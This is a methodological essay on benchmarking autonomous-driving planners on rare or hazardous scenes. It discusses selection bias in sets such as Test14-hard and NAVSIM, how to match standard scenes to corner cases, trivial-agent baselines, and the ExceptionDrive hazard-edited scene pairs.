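Some selection rules select scenes containing things that seldom appear in ordinary driving. The largest public dataset built this way is the Waymo end-to-end set, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Xu and colleagues wrote mining rules for categories such as construction zones, cyclists losing control, aggressive cut-ins, animals and debris on the road, and emergency vehicles.

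In a test on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs, the automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those miles, or roughly 0.03% of the total, which is the basis for the statement that these situations make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. The figure depends on the rules and the reviewers as well as on how often such situations occur. Stricter reviewers would have produced a smaller percentage without making the scenes they kept any rarer.

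The automatic rules use labels that Waymo's own software assigned to the recordings, so an object that the software didn't detect may never trigger a rule. Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but they can't restore scenes they were never shown. The set may therefore lack some of the objects that are hardest to detect. Xu and colleagues partly compensate by using Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for particular rare objects.

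They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100, and their own dataset scored much higher than the others. Gemini helped find some of those scenes, so this check is not fully independent. Their baseline agent is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash, so it could have a small advantage on the scenes Gemini found if related models notice the same objects. Some cities also appear only in the test split, so a poor test score can reflect an unfamiliar city as well as an unusual event.

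KITScenes LongTail, the set on which UniAD did so badly, has 1,000 nine-second scenarios. For part of the set, Wagner and colleagues defined rarity relative to another dataset, nuScenes. They sorted the nuScenes categories from most to least common, added up their shares until they reached 80%, and counted the remaining categories as long-tail. About 88% of nuScenes scenarios take place in daylight, so daylight alone passes the threshold and night driving is long-tail. Straight driving and regular turns together also pass it, so all other manoeuvres are long-tail.

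Whether a category counts as long-tail depends on how finely we divide the categories. If we split the daytime scenarios, which make up 88% of the total, into ten equal groups by weather and hour, each group would have 8.8%. Night, with 12%, would then be the most common category and no longer long-tail.

This rule measures how much a scene differs from nuScenes, which is not the same as how rare it is on the road. The top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h, so overtaking at more than 100 km/h counts as long-tail, although it is routine on a motorway. Motorway training data includes such speeds, so the rule favours agents with broader training over those trained only on nuScenes. Broader training may be an advantage on the road, but it isn't evidence that an agent handles surprises better.

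Wagner and colleagues also added hand-picked scenes, such as road closures, accidents, bad weather and construction zones. They included normal driving at junctions too, which isn't a corner case, to test whether agents follow instructions. An average over the whole set therefore partly reflects ordinary scenes, so results for each scenario type are more informative.

Scenes selected by weather and light are much more common. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls a scenario "hard-to-drive" when conditions such as darkness, fog or heavy rain make driving difficult. In its real-world data, 12% of samples are at night and 20% are in rain, so at least a fifth are in one or the other, hundreds of times the share that Xu and colleagues report for their situations. Darkness and rain mainly test how well an agent sees, and a scene such as an empty road at night may not require an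 unusual plan. These conditions also put agents that rely on cameras at a disadvantage against those with other sensors.

### Keeping the scenes that a planner failed

Choosing hard scenes by running a good planner and keeping the ones it fails makes that planner look worse than it is. Suppose planners A and B each fail at random on 10% of 1,000 scenes, and no scene is harder than any other. If the evaluator uses the 100 scenes A failed as the corner-case set, A scores 0% on the recorded runs and B scores about 90%. B looks far more robust, although the two are equally good.

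This is regression to the mean. Scenes selected for an unusually bad result tend to produce a more normal one next time, because part of the bad result was luck. If A drives the same 100 scenes again, it also scores about 90%.

Real scenes do differ in difficulty, and planners have lasting weaknesses of their own. Let $p_i$ be the chance that A fails scene $i$, and $q_i$ the chance that B fails it, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ over all scenes. On the scenes that A failed once, the expected failure rates in new runs are

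$$\text{A: } \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p}, \qquad \text{B: } \bar q + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{\bar p}.$$

The variance term for A measures how much A's chance of failing varies from scene to scene. The covariance term for B measures how much B tends to fail in the same scenes as A. If both planners have the same average failure rate and vary equally across scenes, the covariance cannot exceed the variance, so A does no better than B on the chosen scenes, even in new runs.

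Suppose both planners always fail the same 50 of the 1,000 scenes, and each also always fails 50 scenes of its own, scattered at random among the rest. Each planner then fails 10% of the full set. When both are rerun on the 100 scenes that A failed, A fails all 100 again and B fails about 53. Rerunning removes the effect of bad luck, but the set still contains only scenes that A is weak on.

### Test14-hard

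Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) made Test14-hard, the most widely used set of difficult nuPlan scenes, this way in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. They ran the rule-based planner PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios from each of fourteen types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenarios per type. For comparison, they selected scenarios at random from the same types to make Test14-random. They concluded that their learned planner, PlanTF, generalises better to long-tail cases.

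Scores are out of 100. In the first three columns of numbers, the other road users replay their recorded motion. The last column gives the change in score between the two sets when the other vehicles react to the planner. IDM is a simpler rule-based planner that follows the car ahead.

| | Test14-random | Test14-hard | Change | Change with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human path | 94.0 | 86.0 | −8.1 | −7.1 |
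| IDM | 70.4 | 56.2 | −14.2 | −10.2 |
| PlanTF | 86.5 | 72.7 | −13.8 | −18.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 | 65.1 | −25.0 | −16.5 |

With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed loses 11 points more than PlanTF. The scenes were picked using PDM-Closed, which may explain its unusually large loss. The gap is weak evidence that rule-based planners in general are fragile, because IDM is also rule-based and loses about as much as PlanTF, although IDM starts lower and so has less room to fall.

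With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed loses less than PlanTF. This may be because Cheng and colleagues selected the scenes using replayed traffic. If so, running PDM-Closed with reactive traffic gives a result partly independent of the run used to select the scenes. Reactive traffic also affects the planners in other ways, so the table can't prove this. But it does show that Test14-hard is poor evidence about the robustness of PDM-Closed, or of planners built from it. Comparisons between planners unrelated to PDM-Closed are safer. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* is one paper that still uses the set.

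The simulator can also cause failures. Hallgarten and colleagues found 51 scenarios in Val14 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60%. Twenty were simulation failures: in thirteen, the car's starting position was off the road or too close to an obstacle, and in seven, an object appeared so suddenly that a collision was imminent. In eight more, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, such as by running a red light. These 28 scenarios, more than half of the total, therefore had little to do with planning. Test14-hard probably contains some scenes like these, but the human path's score of 86 suggests that most of its scenes can be driven well.

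### NAVSIM's filter

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a milder version of selection by failure, which selects scenes using a simple agent that keeps its current speed and heading. NAVSIM scores each plan from 0 to 1 and removes every scene where this constant-velocity agent scores above 0.8. It also removes scenes where the recorded human path scores below 0.8, because those may contain labelling errors or have no acceptable solution.

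Filtering lowers the constant-velocity agent's average from 79% to 22% and raises the human's from 91% to 95%, partly because it removes scenes where the agent succeeds and scenes where the human fails. The filter therefore penalises agents that mostly continue their past motion and favours the human driver over any agent. It gives no direct advantage to one serious planner over another, which makes it fairer than Test14-hard. It mainly removes stationary scenes and fast, straight driving, so the remaining scenes also differ from ordinary ones in speed.

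A scene where a constant-velocity agent fails is not necessarily hard for other agents. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 on navtest, the filtered test set, for an agent trained with extra simulated data, which is about the same as the human score. The designers of NAVSIM call these scenes challenging, but Xu and colleagues count NAVSIM among the datasets that mostly contain normal driving, and Liu and colleagues use navtest as their normal set. The same filter was applied to navtrain, the matching training set, so agents trained on it have already seen similar scenes.

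Requiring the human driver to score at least 0.8 can discard real emergencies. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero, but Xu and colleagues point out that a car may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid a crash. If the human driver did so, the filter drops the scene.

### Choosing more fairly

The simplest protection against selection on failure is to keep the planners under comparison, and their close relatives, out of the selection. If evaluators want to use failures anyway, they should run several planners of different kinds and keep the scenes that most of them fail. Suppose five planners each fail at random on 10% of scenes. The chance that at least three fail the same scene by luck is

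$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

so about 9 scenes in 1,000 would enter the set by luck alone, compared with 100 when a single planner does the selecting. Five planners with the same design would share their weaknesses, though, and the set would still be biased against that design.

Evaluators should also discard the selection runs and score every planner on new runs with new random seeds. If a planner and simulator are deterministic, a rerun will reproduce the same failure, so the only remedy is to use different selectors. *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses simple motion profiles as selectors for its Test14-Inter set and keeps cases that regular manoeuvres can't easily solve. As with NAVSIM, evaluators then don't need to use any of the serious planners in the comparison to select scenes.

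Evaluators should write down the selection rule, with all its thresholds, before they run the agents, and publish the identifiers of the chosen scenes. Otherwise they could try several thresholds and keep the one that makes their agent look best. With nuScenes-corner, including or excluding turns changes whether the corner cases look harder than normal driving.

Each scene also needs a check that a competent driver could have handled it, because scenes that nobody can solve lower all scores and make the agents look more alike. NAVSIM uses the human driver's recorded path as this check, and raters of the Waymo set had to find at least one acceptable path for each rated moment. Altered scenes have no human recording, so *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* tests planners only on scenarios that its judges considered avoidable. A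 reactive planner failed 8% of them, which confirms that most have a solution.

Evaluators should remove scenes that any of the agents saw in training. The official split may not exclude them all, since *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology* notes that some of nuPlan's validation scenes also occur in its training set. Near-duplicates may remain even after identical scenes are removed, because two scenes from one drive can show the same street and the same cars minutes apart. *S2Planner* (2026) recommends splitting by whole driving log when developers take a validation set from NAVSIM's training data. If evaluators can't check what an agent was trained on, they can compare its scores on Val14 and a set like Train14, which *Sequence of Expert* describes as having the same number and mix of scenarios as Val14 but drawn only from nuPlan's training data. An agent that does much better on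 Train14 has probably memorised some of its training scenes.

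## Choose standard scenes that match them

The gap between an agent's scores on the two sets includes the effect of the hazards and of anything else that differs between the sets, such as speed, light or country. The choice of standard set determines how many of these other differences remain.

### Kinds of standard set

| Standard set | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
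| Whole benchmark | Usually cameras and labelling | Everything else, and it contains the corner cases |
| Benchmark without the corner cases | Usually cameras and labelling | Speed, manoeuvre, light, weather, place, traffic |
| Random sample of that remainder | The same, on average | The same, plus sampling error |
| Earlier frames of the same drive | Car, cameras, city, weather, light | Speed, manoeuvre, traffic |
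| Scenes matched one to one | Every feature used for matching | Every feature left out |

Papers often use the whole benchmark because other papers have published scores on it. But if the corner cases come from that benchmark, they count on both sides of the comparison. Let $\pi$ be their share of the frames, $C$ the average score on them and $S$ the average on the other frames. The average over the whole benchmark is

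$$W = (1-\pi)S + \pi C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C - W = (1-\pi)(C - S).$$

Every gap therefore shrinks by the fraction $\pi$, and so does the difference between two agents' gaps. A 2024 paper by Li, Yu and colleagues, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, has numbers that illustrate this. BEV-Planner, a simple camera-based agent, has an average displacement error of 0.55 metres on nuScenes and 0.81 metres on the frames with a command to turn, which make up about 13% of the total. The apparent gap is 0.26 metres. On the other frames its error is 0.51 metres, so the full gap is 0.30. (The paper prints 0.48 for those frames, but its errors at one, two and three seconds average 0.51.)

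Readers can calculate $S$ from $W$, $C$ and $\pi$, as long as the scores are averages over the same frames. The correction is small for Turning-nuScenes, which *PrismAD* uses alongside the full validation set, because it contains only 17 of that set's 150 scenes.

Removing the corner cases from the standard set avoids counting them twice, but the remaining scenes may not be ordinary driving. For example, *Centaur* (2025) takes its safety-critical set, navsafe, from navtest, and NAVSIM's filter had already removed much ordinary driving from navtest.

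The whole benchmark can be a poor match even when it contains none of the corner cases. *CriticalScenes* (2026) tests agents on 20 generated scenarios and on the full nuScenes validation set. This comparison suits the paper's purpose, which is to check whether fine-tuning on hazards has harmed ordinary driving. It would be a weak measure of how much the hazards lower agents' performance, because the 20 scenarios come from a few recorded scenes that may differ from the other scenes in many ways.

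A random sample has the same expected score as the set it comes from and takes less time to run, which helps with slow closed-loop tests. Sampling within scenario types, as in Test14-random, keeps the mix of manoeuvres similar.

Using earlier frames of the same drive is an easy way to keep the weather, light and cameras the same. Each frame and the period the agent plans for have to end before the hazard comes into view. If a cyclist appears 12 seconds into a scene and the agent plans three seconds ahead, only frames from the first nine seconds qualify. Speed and manoeuvre still need checking, because the car may have been cruising at 50 km/h in those frames and turning at 15 km/h when the cyclist appeared.

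One-to-one matching gives the most control. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, used a simple version to compare driving in Boston and Singapore. They described each input with three numbers and paired each Singapore input with the most similar Boston input. Their definition sets no limit on how different the two can be, so a Singapore scene is paired even if nothing in the Boston data resembles it. They acknowledge that their estimates depend on the quality of the pairs, and that most pairs show common situations.

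### What to match on

The list should include anything outside the hazard that affects the score: speed, manoeuvre, navigation command, light, weather, city, traffic density, cameras, and whether the agent saw the place in training. Some of these can affect the score more than the hazard does.

Country and cameras are two of the things to match. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, ran planners trained on nuScenes, without further training, on 465 German drives of 20 seconds each. The paper doesn't describe these drives as hazardous. SparseDrive-S went from an average error of 0.61 metres on nuScenes to 4.22 in Germany, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 2.73%. Their own planner's average error went from 0.71 to 2.31 metres. If someone had used the German drives as the corner-case set and nuScenes as the standard set, the new planner's gap between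 the two would have been about 2 metres smaller than SparseDrive-S's, but that difference would not have been evidence about corner cases.

Changing the city alone can raise a planner's error. Cui and colleagues report that a planner trained in Boston had an error of 1.47 metres in Boston and 4.47 metres in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. When they trained the same model in Singapore instead, its error was 3.52 metres in Singapore and 4.12 metres in Boston. How much error a new city adds therefore depends on where the agent was trained, and it will differ between agents from different developers.

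Agents also remember individual streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained each agent twice, once on the original training set and once on a set that shares almost no places with its test set, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training. At places where a drive in the original training set had passed within five metres in the same direction, DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points lower (out of 100) when trained on the other set. At other places, the difference was only 0.7 points. If the standard scenes are on familiar streets and the corner cases are not, part of the gap between their scores comes from the agent's memory of those streets.

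The definition of a manoeuvre also affects the results. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2026), Tang, Feng and colleagues compared VAD's results on straight driving and on turns. Its displacement error was 0.62 metres on straight driving and about 0.91 metres on turns, whichever way they selected the turns. Its collision rate fell from 0.33% on straight driving to 0.18% on turns when they selected frames by navigation command, but rose to 0.38% on Turning-nuScenes. That set has 680 frames from 17 scenes, or 40 per scene, so it seems to contain whole scenes, including the straight stretches before and after the turn. An evaluator should match on the manoeuvre and the command separately, because a car with a command to turn left may still be driving straight towards the junction.

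### Matching step by step

Statisticians developed matching to compare treated and untreated people when treatment was not randomly assigned. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, Elizabeth Stuart's 2010 review, stresses that matching should be done without looking at the outcomes. Here the "treatment" is the hazard, and the outcomes are the agents' scores. The procedure can match whole scenes or one chosen frame from each scene.

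1. List the features to match on, and measure each one before the hazard comes into view.
2. Apply the corner-case rule to the pool of standard scenes and remove any that qualify.
3. Require an exact match on categories: cameras, city, day or night, wet or dry, manoeuvre, navigation command, and whether a training drive passed the place.
4. Set a band for each number, for example speed within 1 metre per second and nearby vehicles within five.
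5. For each corner case, choose the closest standard scene within all the bands, and use each standard scene only once. To add up differences in unlike units, first divide each by the feature's standard deviation.
6. Check the balance of the two sets on every feature, and tighten the bands if it is poor.
7. Report how many corner cases have no match, and what they are.

The usual balance check is the standardised mean difference. For a feature with means $\bar x_C$ and $\bar x_S$ and standard deviations $s_C$ and $s_S$ in the two sets, it is

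$$d = \frac{\bar x_C - \bar x_S}{\sqrt{(s_C^2 + s_S^2)/2}} .$$

Many statisticians treat an absolute $d$ below 0.1 as good balance and one above 0.25 as a problem. For a category, the mean is the share of scenes in it, $p$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Las Vegas, for example, supplies 33.5% of the original NAVSIM test scenes and 55.6% of the test scenes in Poh and colleagues' new split, which gives a $d$ of 0.46. The denominator should stay at its value before matching, so that a change in spread can't make the balance look better or worse. A significance test is a poor substitute because it can fail to detect an imbalance when few scenes are left.

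With nine features, many corner cases will have no exact match. One remedy is to match on a single number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a scene with given features belongs to the corner-case set. Two scenes with the same propensity score can have very different speeds, so it's still worth matching directly on the features that affect the score most.

Corner cases with no matching standard scene are often the most extreme, such as a fast overtake at night in snow. If 30 of 100 corner cases have no match, the gap between corner-case and standard scores covers only the other 70. The report should also include the agents' scores on the unmatched 30.

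### An example with speed

Suppose 80 of 100 corner-case scenes are on fast roads and 20 on slow ones, while the standard pool has 200 fast scenes and 800 slow ones. These are two invented agents' displacement errors in metres:

| | Slow, standard | Slow, corner case | Fast, standard | Fast, corner case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

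Hazards cost A 0.1 metres at either speed and cost B nothing. But B is much worse on fast roads, and most of the corner cases are fast. Matching draws 80 fast scenes and 20 slow ones from the standard pool, which changes the result:

| | Corner cases | Whole pool | Gap | Matched set | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.92 | 0.58 | +0.34 | 0.82 | +0.10 |
| Agent B | 1.04 | 0.56 | +0.48 | 1.04 | 0 |

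Matching the standard scenes to the corner cases reduces the standardised mean difference for the share of fast scenes from 1.5 to 0. The gap between B's corner-case and standard-scene errors disappears, so B is the more robust agent, although A looked more robust before matching. B's error on the corner cases is still larger than A's.

Slow corner cases, like most of those in nuScenes-corner, cause the opposite problem: an unmatched comparison can hide a real cost of the hazards.

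### Overmatching

Matching on a feature that makes a scene a corner case removes the effect the comparison is meant to measure. Epidemiologists call this overmatching. For example, Liao and colleagues defined the congestion class of nuScenes-corner by the number of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. If an evaluator matches these scenes on traffic density, the standard scenes will be just as crowded, and any agent will score about the same on both sets. If the evaluator first removes all crowded scenes from the standard pool, no standard scenes will match.

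Matching on the driver's reaction causes the same problem but is harder to notice. People slow down for roadworks, so an evaluator who matches on speed inside the construction zone will pick standard scenes in which the car is also slow, perhaps because of other obstructions. Matching on speed 100 metres before the first cone is better. As a rule, a feature is safe to match on if it would have been the same without the hazard.

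The right list of features to match can differ between classes in the same set. In KITScenes LongTail, the German set that Wagner and colleagues built, it makes sense to match approach speed for construction zones. For overtaking at more than 100 km/h, high speed is part of the definition, so matching on it would narrow the comparison to how much harder overtaking is than ordinary driving at the same speed. That comparison may be more useful, but the report has to make clear which one the gap measures.

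Editing a hazard into a copy of a recorded scene avoids most of this work. Luo and colleagues, for example, keep the navigation command, the history and the agent's settings the same for both versions.

### Trivial agents as a measure of difficulty

Running a trivial agent on both the corner-case and standard scenes helps check whether one set is harder for reasons the matching missed. The simplest option is a constant-velocity agent, like the one NAVSIM uses to filter scenes. Another is an agent that learns from the car's own motion, without cameras or other sensors that show the road.

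Li and colleagues tested one agent of each kind on nuScenes. The second, Ego-MLP, did about as well as leading camera-based agents. It is a small neural network that receives only the navigation command and "ego status" (speed, acceleration and yaw angle). The VAD and UniAD versions in this comparison also received ego status in their planning modules.

| Agent | Uses cameras | Displacement error | Collision rate |
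|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% |

Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes. Replacing all of the driving agent VAD's images with blanks raised its error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect anything. Setting its speed input to zero raised the error to 6.16 metres. An agent can therefore score well on nuScenes largely by continuing the car's current motion, and an agent that does this will show a large gap between its nuScenes score and its score on any set where that stops working.

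Later work has changed both the benchmarks and the agents. On NAVSIM's filtered test set, Poh and colleagues' Ego-MLP scores 64.9, compared with 80.7 to 93.1 for three agents that use sensors. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which presents another German dataset, lists a constant-velocity agent and the recorded human path alongside seven planners. Tang and colleagues blame the design of the agents as well as the data, and built AdaptiveAD to rely less on ego status, but it still relies heavily on its speed input. Setting that input to zero raises its error on nuScenes from 0.47 to 4.08 metres and lowers its Bench2Drive driving score from 49 to 20.

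Poh and colleagues' results are among the few that can test whether a trivial agent measures difficulty well. LTF, a camera-based agent, scored 80.7 on the original test set after training on the original training set, and 80.4 on the new test set after training on the new split. Ego-MLP, which can't recognise a place, gained 2.3 points between the same two tests, which suggests that the new test set is easier. LTF's small drop may therefore understate the effect of losing familiar places. The table shows each agent's change minus Ego-MLP's change, alongside the same difference measured on identical scenes.

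| Agent | Change between test sets | Minus Ego-MLP's change | Same subtraction on identical scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | −0.3 | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −4.4 | −4.5 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 |

The correction works well for LTF and DiffusionDrive but overshoots for DrivoR, perhaps because an agent that already scores 93 can't score much higher on easier scenes.

Without such a check, an easier test set can look like good generalisation. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on simulated city streets in Parma and tested it on familiar streets and on unfamiliar scenes that included motorways. It collided in 3.75% of 400 familiar episodes and 2.75% of the unfamiliar ones. They put this down mainly to motorways having fewer complex interactions. A trivial agent on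 both sets could have helped to show how much easier the motorways were. (The second figure is also odd, because the paper describes 100 unfamiliar episodes and 2.75% of 100 isn't a whole number.)

A trivial agent measures how predictable the right path is, but not other kinds of difficulty. Fog on a straight road, for example, doesn't affect it. When a pedestrian steps out, it fails because of the hazard itself, so subtracting its change in score would remove part of the effect being measured, much as overmatching does. It is safer to report its scores next to the other agents' than to use them to correct every gap.

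### Two comparisons across datasets

*Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that can write out its reasoning before it chooses an action, such as slowing down in its lane. The tests used 574 NAVSIM samples and six external sets of 96 to 108 samples each: night driving, rain or snow, construction zones, complex intersections, dense urban traffic, and traffic signs. The share of correct actions fell from 80.14% on NAVSIM to an average of 65.47% on the external sets. Consistency, the share of complex scenes in which the action fits the written reasoning under fixed rules, fell from 97.20% to 85.18%. A planner that overlooks a hazard in both its reasoning and its action can still be scored as consistent.

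The construction and traffic-sign samples come from two public datasets and the others from private recordings, so places, cameras and labelling may differ from NAVSIM's. The standard set isn't ordinary, since Yang and colleagues label three quarters of the NAVSIM samples as complex. They report external results only for their own planner, so its gap between standard and external scenes can't be compared with another planner's.

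With about 600 samples on each side, the drop in correct actions is still far too large to be chance, so this planner's NAVSIM score overstates how well it does on these other sources. Among the external sets, traffic signs and low visibility have the lowest scores on both measures, which suggests looking for weaknesses there. But with about 100 samples each, even the 12-point difference in correct actions between night driving and low visibility has a margin of error of about 13 points. Ordinary daytime samples from the same sources would help to separate the effect of the hazards from the effect of changing datasets.

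The second comparison comes from Cui and colleagues, who ran planners trained on Boston data on 100 scenarios from KITScenes LongTail. They call it a "preliminary stress test" and point out that it combines a new country with unusual events. The unadapted planner, whose error in Boston was about 1.5 metres, had these errors in Germany:

| Scenario type | Scenarios | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 35 | 7.19 m |
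| Specifically selected | 18 | 9.47 m |
| Construction zone | 6 | 9.95 m |
| Snow and wintry mix | 6 | 14.98 m |
| Heavy rain | 10 | 19.41 m |
| Overtaking or lane change | 20 | 25.76 m |
| Night | 5 | 42.85 m |
| All | 100 | 14.95 m |

Speed probably explains much of the variation. At 100 km/h, a plan to stand still would have an average error of 49 metres over three seconds, so the night result could come from a planner that badly underestimates motorway speeds. The intersections are the closest to a standard set here, because Wagner and colleagues included normal driving at junctions. The planner's error there is almost five times its error in Boston. Its error in construction zones is less than 3 metres higher than at intersections, and there are only six construction zones.

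The test can also compare planners on the same 100 scenarios. Three versions that Cui and colleagues had trained further had average errors between 13.58 and 13.93 metres, at least a metre lower than the unadapted planner's. Each result comes from a single training run, and in another of their experiments, repeating the same method on different hardware changed the error by up to 0.86 metres. These results therefore can't rank the three versions, and even their lead over the unadapted planner needs to be confirmed with repeated runs. To measure how much the unusual events add to the error, the evaluators would need ordinary German scenes from the same cameras, matched on speed.

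## Make pairs by adding a hazard to the same scene

Adding a hazard to a copy of a recorded scene controls even for features the evaluator didn't list, because the street, the light, the traffic and the car's speed are the same in both versions. Matching separate scenes controls only for the listed features. The original scene and its edited copy form a source–edited pair. Subtracting an agent's result on the source from its result on the edited copy shows the effect of the edit, and averaging this difference over many pairs estimates the effect of the hazard on that agent.

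Adding a hazard to a recorded scene gives a close match but makes the scene less realistic. An image editor may smear edges or change parts of the picture it should have left alone, and the agent may react to those flaws. The car's recorded motion may also not fit the edited scene. For example, a car may be doing 50 km/h on a clear road when the editor adds a collapsed road surface 15 metres ahead. A careful driver who saw the hole from 100 metres away would already have slowed down, so the agent has to plan from a speed and position that such a driver would not have been in. This matters less for a child who runs out from behind a van, because a driver could not have seen the child much earlier.

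### How ExceptionDrive was built

Luo and colleagues started from 850 nuScenes scenes and 21 hazard tasks, such as a hidden pedestrian entering the car's path or a collapsed road surface blocking the lane. They made their pairs in five steps:

1. **Screening.** The scenes and tasks give 850 × 21 = 17,850 combinations. A vision-language model checked whether each hazard would fit the scene and kept 3,446 combinations (19.3%).
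2. **Editing.** The model chose a location and wrote instructions for each camera view, and an image editor added the hazard.
3. **Review.** A vision-language model rejected 265 edits for faults such as implausible physics or views that disagreed, which left 3,181 pairs.
4. **Audit.** People inspected 168 randomly chosen pairs that the model had approved, and 163 passed.
5. **Locating the hazard.** A perception model estimated the four corners of a hazard region on the ground. For tasks such as traffic signals, the region is the area the car must not enter.

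With 5 faulty pairs out of 168, the true share of faulty pairs is probably between 1% and 7%, or roughly 30 to 220 of the 3,181. That is too few to explain failure rates of around 80%.

Agents trained on nuScenes have probably seen most of the 850 source scenes, since 850 matches the number of official nuScenes training and validation scenes combined (700 + 150). An agent may follow a memorized path into the hazard, which it might not do on a new street.

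### What the scores measure

The recorded human path may run straight through the new hazard, so Luo and colleagues score the agent's plan against the hazard region instead. For pair $i$, they sweep the outline of the car along the plan for the edited scene. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the swept area touches the hazard region and 0 otherwise, and let $d_i$ be the shortest distance between the two. With a required clearance of $d_{\text{safe}}$, the two main scores are

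$$\text{Unsafe Rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i, \qquad \text{Clearance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\,1\right).$$

A third score, trajectory shift, is the average distance between the agent's plans for the source and edited scenes:

$$\text{Shift} = \frac{1}{N(T+1)}\sum_{i,\,t}\lVert p^{\,\text{edited}}_{i,t} - p^{\,\text{source}}_{i,t}\rVert ,$$

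where the sum covers all $N$ pairs and the $T+1$ points of each plan.

Suppose a car's source plan is to continue at 8 metres per second, covering 24 metres in three seconds. The hazard region begins 14 metres ahead of the front bumper. A plan to brake at 2 metres per second squared covers 15 metres in that time and still enters the region, so it gets the same Unsafe Rate and Clearance as a plan that ignores the hazard. Only the shift differs, at 3.25 metres for the braking plan and zero for the other. Braking at 3 metres per second squared stops the car after 10.7 metres, which is safe.

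The table shows results for seven agents. The last column gives the average credit for plans that stay out of the region, calculated by dividing the clearance score by the share of plans that do so.

| Agent | Unsafe Rate | Clearance | Shift | Credit when outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m | 91% |
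| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m | 62% |

The agents change their plans only slightly when the hazard is added. In the example above, the largest average shift, 2.20 metres, would correspond to braking at only about 1.4 metres per second squared. A small average shift can also come from a few strong reactions among many plans that barely change.

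### Ignoring the hazard or reacting too little

The main results table in ExceptionDrive covers only the plans for the edited scenes. It doesn't show how often the source plans would have crossed the same regions, and without that baseline an Unsafe Rate of 80% could mean several things. These three agents are invented:

| | Source plan crosses the region | Edited plan crosses the region | Change |
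|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 82% | 80% | −2 points |
| Agent B | 99% | 80% | −19 points |
| Agent C | 65% | 80% | +15 points |

Agent A drives almost as if the hazard weren't there. Agent B avoids about a fifth of the hazards in its way. Agent C does worse than if it had kept to its original plan, perhaps because it swerves the wrong way or because flaws in the images confuse it.

Counting pairs gives more detail. Suppose an agent's source plan crosses the region in 900 of 1,000 pairs and its edited plan in 800:

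| | Edited plan crosses | Edited plan stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Source plan crosses** | 780 | 120 |
| **Source plan stays out** | 20 | 80 |

The agent avoided 120 (13%) of the 900 hazards in its way. In 80 other pairs the hazard was never in its way, but the Unsafe Rate still counts those pairs as successes.

The evaluator can then use the shift to divide the 780 failures into those where the agent ignored the hazard and those where it reacted too little. Plans would shift somewhat even without a hazard, so the evaluator needs a threshold, such as the shift that 95% of harmless edits stay below. If the shift is below the threshold in 600 of the 780 failures, the agent ignored 67% of the hazards in its way, reacted too little to 20% and avoided 13%. Calculating the shift already requires both plans for every pair, so Luo and colleagues could do this analysis without new runs.

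Results by hazard family suggest that the two agents may often ignore the hazard. AutoVLA's clearance score is between 9.6% and 12.9% in all six families, and Impromptu VLA's is between 17.9% and 20.3%. Blocked lanes, traffic signals and damaged roads look very different, so if an agent recognised only some of them, its scores would probably vary more. We would expect similar scores across families if the agents mostly kept to their original plans and sometimes missed the hazard region by luck. Only the source scores could confirm this.

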